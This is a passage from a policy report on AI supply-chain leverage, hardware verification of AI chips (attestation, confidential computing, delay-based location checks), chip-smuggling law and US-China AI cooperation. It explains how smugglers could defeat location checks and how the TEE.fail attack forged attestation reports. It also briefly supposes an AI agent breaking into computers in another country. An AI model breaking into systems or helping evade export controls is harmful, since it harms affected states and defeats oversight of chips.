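China's controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, met both conditions because China earns little from selling them and foreign factories held small stocks. After China began requiring export licences in April 2025, some Western car plants stopped work within weeks. China announced wider controls that October. Within the month, the United States agreed to suspend a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China suspended the wider controls in return. China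 could repeat this with other materials. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%.

The same thing happened to the Dutch government that autumn. It issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner would move technology and production abroad. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, where the company finished most of its chips. The chips were simple and cheap, but European carmakers could not build cars without them, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order.

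### Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories

The Netherlands has a much stronger chokepoint in ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on leading chips. In principle, the Dutch government could respond to an American shutoff of AI models by refusing to license exports of these machines.

Withholding ASML's machines would be a clumsy way for the Netherlands to put pressure on the United States. Access to a model can be cut off within hours, whereas a chip factory could keep using the machines it already has and would be disrupted only as parts and servicing ran short. Most of Nvidia's leading chips come from factories in Taiwan, so to hurt American AI the Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC, a company in a third country that had done them no harm. The United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources for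 these machines, which ASML builds in San Diego. ASML would also lose its best customers, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for defence. In the calculation above, C is very large and r is small.

The Dutch government would also have to make the decision, while all of Europe would benefit. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that lacking a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. A threat would be more credible if other members had agreed in advance to compensate the Dutch for carrying it out.

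Leverage of this kind seems to work better for modest aims. Washington wanted Europe in Pax Silica, and France got the informal assurance about ASML's exports before it dropped its objections. Nobody had to threaten to stop the world's chip production. A government loses little by withholding a signature, and it can do so again the next time the other side wants one.

If Taiwan stopped exporting advanced chips, American AI companies would run short much sooner than after a Dutch embargo. But Taiwan depends on American weapons and hopes for American help against a Chinese attack, so it would be risking its survival to win a trade dispute. Taiwan has been more willing to use chips against a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, but suspended them within days when South Africa asked for talks.

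Some Taiwanese regard the chip factories as a "silicon shield", believing that the United States would defend the island because it needs the chips and that China would hesitate to attack for the same reason. American export controls have weakened China's reason to hesitate, since it has less to lose from the destruction of factories whose best products it is barred from buying. In a war, the factories would probably stop even if no missile hit them, because they need a constant supply of foreign parts, chemicals and technical help. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines there remotely. Bloomberg's economists put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output.

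A loss on that scale gives every government a reason for caution, but nobody could credibly threaten to cause it in an ordinary dispute. The danger is that a blockade or a collision at sea could cause it without anyone intending to. Each side also has reason to reduce its own exposure. In September 2025, Lutnick suggested that half of the chips America needs should be made in the United States, but Taiwan's government refused. As more of that production moves to Arizona, an American president would lose less by staying out of a war over Taiwan.

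## Technical checks that reduce how much trust is needed

Treaties about AI hardware rely on trust, but engineers have found ways to check some claims remotely. A chip can prove which firmware it is running, a cloud company can process data it cannot read, and the delay in a chip's reply can be used to calculate the farthest away it could be. These checks still require trust in someone, usually the chipmaker.

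### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a chip send a distant party a cryptographic report proving what hardware it is and what software it is running. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key that should never leave it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key, using a root key that it keeps private. Anyone who trusts the root key can then confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

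To test a chip, the checker sends it a random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The chip measures its firmware and settings, producing short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters either. It signs these measurements together with the random number and sends them back. In the version Nvidia describes, the company's own service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's free monitoring service for data centres, runs this test daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

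If the check passes, the ministry knows that it has just received a response from a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware, but not which country the chip is in, who else uses it, or whether the firmware has a hidden flaw. The ministry could verify the response on its own computers, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values. If the US government could make Nvidia sign a false certificate, a doctored chip would pass.

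Attestation therefore protects a foreign state much better against a dishonest cloud company than against the United States. An American developer with equipment in the Gulf is in a better position, because the company it has to trust is American.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides a customer's data from the company that operates the machines. The server's main processor creates a sealed virtual machine and encrypts its memory, so that the data centre's administrators can't read it. The virtual machine and the AI chip then exchange keys and encrypt the data they send each other. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's attestation report and forwards the AI chip's report to Nvidia. A cautious customer sends its data only if both reports pass. Microsoft has rented out H100s with confidential computing since 2024.

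The operator cannot see the customer's questions, the model's answers or the weights, but it can see whose account is in use, when, and how much data and electricity the work takes, and it can switch the machine off. This secrecy makes export controls harder to enforce. Under American rules, data centres are now expected to know how much computing power Chinese companies rent, and an operator that can't look inside a virtual machine will find it harder to notice that a front company is training a large model.

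The protection is weakest against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that records data passing between a server's memory and its circuit board. They used it to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could forge reports and make an unprotected AI job look protected. On AMD processors, they recovered keys from software running inside a sealed virtual machine but did not get the attestation key. Both manufacturers replied that their designs do not cover physical attacks.

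That exclusion is reasonable for a guarded building in Virginia, but less so abroad, where the host state may control the guards. The risk to a model's weights also grows with the number of servers and sites that hold copies. Confidential computing is useful alongside guards and cameras that the developer controls, but it does not replace them well.

### Who holds the encryption keys

A state can store its records in a foreign cloud and keep the encryption key at home in a tamper-resistant device, so that an order under the CLOUD Act yields only encrypted data. Cloud companies also sell "customer-managed" keys that stay on the provider's hardware. The customer decides who may use these keys, but the provider still holds them, so a buyer should ask where the device that stores the keys is and who can open it.

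The encryption key still has to leave the state's own device when an AI model works on the data. With confidential computing, the device can release the key only to a virtual machine that has passed attestation. The state then doesn't have to trust the cloud company's staff, but it does have to trust Nvidia, either Intel or AMD, and its own engineers to configure the system correctly. It also takes on the risk of losing the records if it loses the key, and the service stops if the connection to the device fails.

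Developers can protect weights abroad in the same way. An American company could keep the key to its weights in California and release it only to chips in Abu Dhabi that pass the test. If relations broke down, the company could stop releasing the key, which would make the encrypted copies on the campus useless. This would not help if someone had already copied the weights from a running machine.

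### Locating a chip by signal delay

On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). A location check is meant to expose this kind of diversion. Several reference servers in known places send signals to a chip and time its replies.

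Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A signal has to go out and come back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

from the server. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km away. Signals travel faster through air than through fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could stretch the limit to 1,500 km. That would still not reach Hainan.

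Delay can only make a chip look farther away. Cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Suppose a chip is 600 km away, so the signal needs at least 6 milliseconds, and signing and detours add another 4. The reply then shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is somewhere it shouldn't be, since a bad connection would give the same result.

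The check also needs a server close to the chip. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China. An ordinary network may not be that fast.

All of this assumes that the chip's private key exists only inside the chip. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copies it to a computer in Singapore, the computer will give fast, correctly signed answers while the chip runs in Shenzhen. A chip that nobody connects to the internet gives no answers, and the supplier can't tell from that whether it is smuggled, broken or in storage.

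The Decoder reports that Nvidia's software infers a chip's country from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that the software compares the delay with a table of expected response times. This is less secure than a strict distance limit, because if the nearest server is far away, a smuggler could add delay until the response times match those expected from the place where the chip is supposed to be.

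### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had made less powerful to comply with American export rules. The United States had just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

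Nvidia replied within a week that its chips had no "kill switches" and that governments should not require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia also argued that a built-in switch would give hackers a way to attack the chips.

No public evidence shows a backdoor in the H20, but neither Beijing's allegation nor Nvidia's denial settles the matter. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to make the allegation even if it was false. Nvidia wanted to keep selling its chips, and Crypto AG's customers had also heard sincere-sounding denials, which proved false.

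The fear about future chips has more support. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, plans to propose next year that advanced chips should need a licence to operate. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If Washington could decline to renew a chip's licence, it could switch the chip off remotely.

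A location check does not disable a chip, but it relies on much of the technology needed to disable one remotely. The chip needs an identity that its owner can't change, firmware that only the manufacturer can sign, and regular contact with the manufacturer's servers. This may reassure an American official, but the owner sees a foreign company that records where the machines are and could add an expiry date in the next update. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence program, which runs on customers' servers, and says the program only reads data and cannot change settings. That answers part of the concern, but customers can't inspect the chip's firmware in the same way, and engineers at Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain learned how hard it is to confirm that a working machine runs the code its maker has disclosed.

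### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's new requirement

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop exported chips from reaching China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version did not require location tracking or remote disabling, and it let the commerce secretary waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

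Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would choose among several kinds of check, including signals from the chip, inspections and sworn statements by companies. Infobae cites a September finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that signals are the cheapest option, and they are also the hardest to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when it should require unannounced ones, because a company that knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The point is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise. The bill gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

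The chip industry has given different accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

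Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Both houses still had to vote at that point, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

Nvidia first offered its Fleet Intelligence software as an option, but Tom's Hardware pointed out that smugglers could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Jensen Huang was about to face questions in Congress about smuggling.

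Nvidia has not given a start date for the measures it announced or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not announced penalties for refusing. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China. Most of the covered chips belong to customers who volunteered, so they are probably not the ones to worry about.

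Honest customers bear some of the burden. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, whose American company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia. He will gladly install the software if it helps his customers get licences, but he worries that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

| Check | What it shows, and to whom | What remains on trust | Status in December 2026 |
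|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The customer or developer learns which chip and firmware answered | The manufacturer's root key and firmware | Deployed |
| Confidential computing | The customer learns that the operator's software can't read its data | The chipmakers and the building's physical security | Deployed, but researchers have demonstrated forged reports |
| Customer-held keys | The customer decides who can unlock stored data | The key device and every machine that receives the key | Deployed |
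| Location check by delay | The supplier learns how far away a chip can be | The chip's private key and the servers' positions | Deployed by Nvidia, with no published results against smugglers |
| Licence to operate | The supplier learns which chips have permission to run | The supplier's willingness to renew | Proposed |

None of these checks can force a supplier to keep providing service. A customer with flawless attestation reports and its own encryption keys would still have lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, although its stored data would have stayed secret. Supplier governments can also change their minds about hosting abroad. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, a Gulf campus that has met every security condition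 in its licences will have no technical remedy.

### What rivals can safely work on together

Rival governments have the most to gain from checks, because they trust each other least, but developing the checks together may expose their secrets to each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of possible cooperation by the risk that joint work could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that cooperation is easier on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and model testing.

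Verification research is relatively safe because it usually confirms a claim one side has already made. For example, a method for proving how much computing power went into a training run does not make anyone's models better. The parties can also limit what a check reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

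An inspector who counts chips may also learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly developed verification method and use it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Argentina and Brazil inspected each other's nuclear sites through ABACC without giving away their centrifuge designs, but they had established methods for measuring uranium. Methods for verifying how a rival uses its AI chips are still at an early stage.

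Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The main danger is that governments and companies will try to shape protocols in their own favour, as they have long done with international standards.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers and software built for safety research can also serve other purposes, and a partner could tamper with them. Testing can expose national secrets, for example when experts check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid these areas. They ranked the areas by reasoning rather than experiment, and the details of a project may matter more than its category.

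A precedent for sharing a safety device with an enemy dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This was possible because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A safeguard for an AI model may be harder to separate from the model itself, since some training methods that make models safer also make them more capable.

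### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

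Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold and assign technical staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

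The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Comparing general methods would resemble the protocol work that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe, but exchanging test questions or results would carry more risk.

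Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check from outside whether an officer or a machine made a military decision.

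Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, neither government appears to have provided those details or disclosed an alert.

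A government may withhold a warning because sending it can be embarrassing and reveal a weakness in its systems, so silence on the channel will be hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in China in a given year, and a 50% chance that Beijing would report it. After a year without an alert, Washington should still put the chance of an unreported incident at about 11%.
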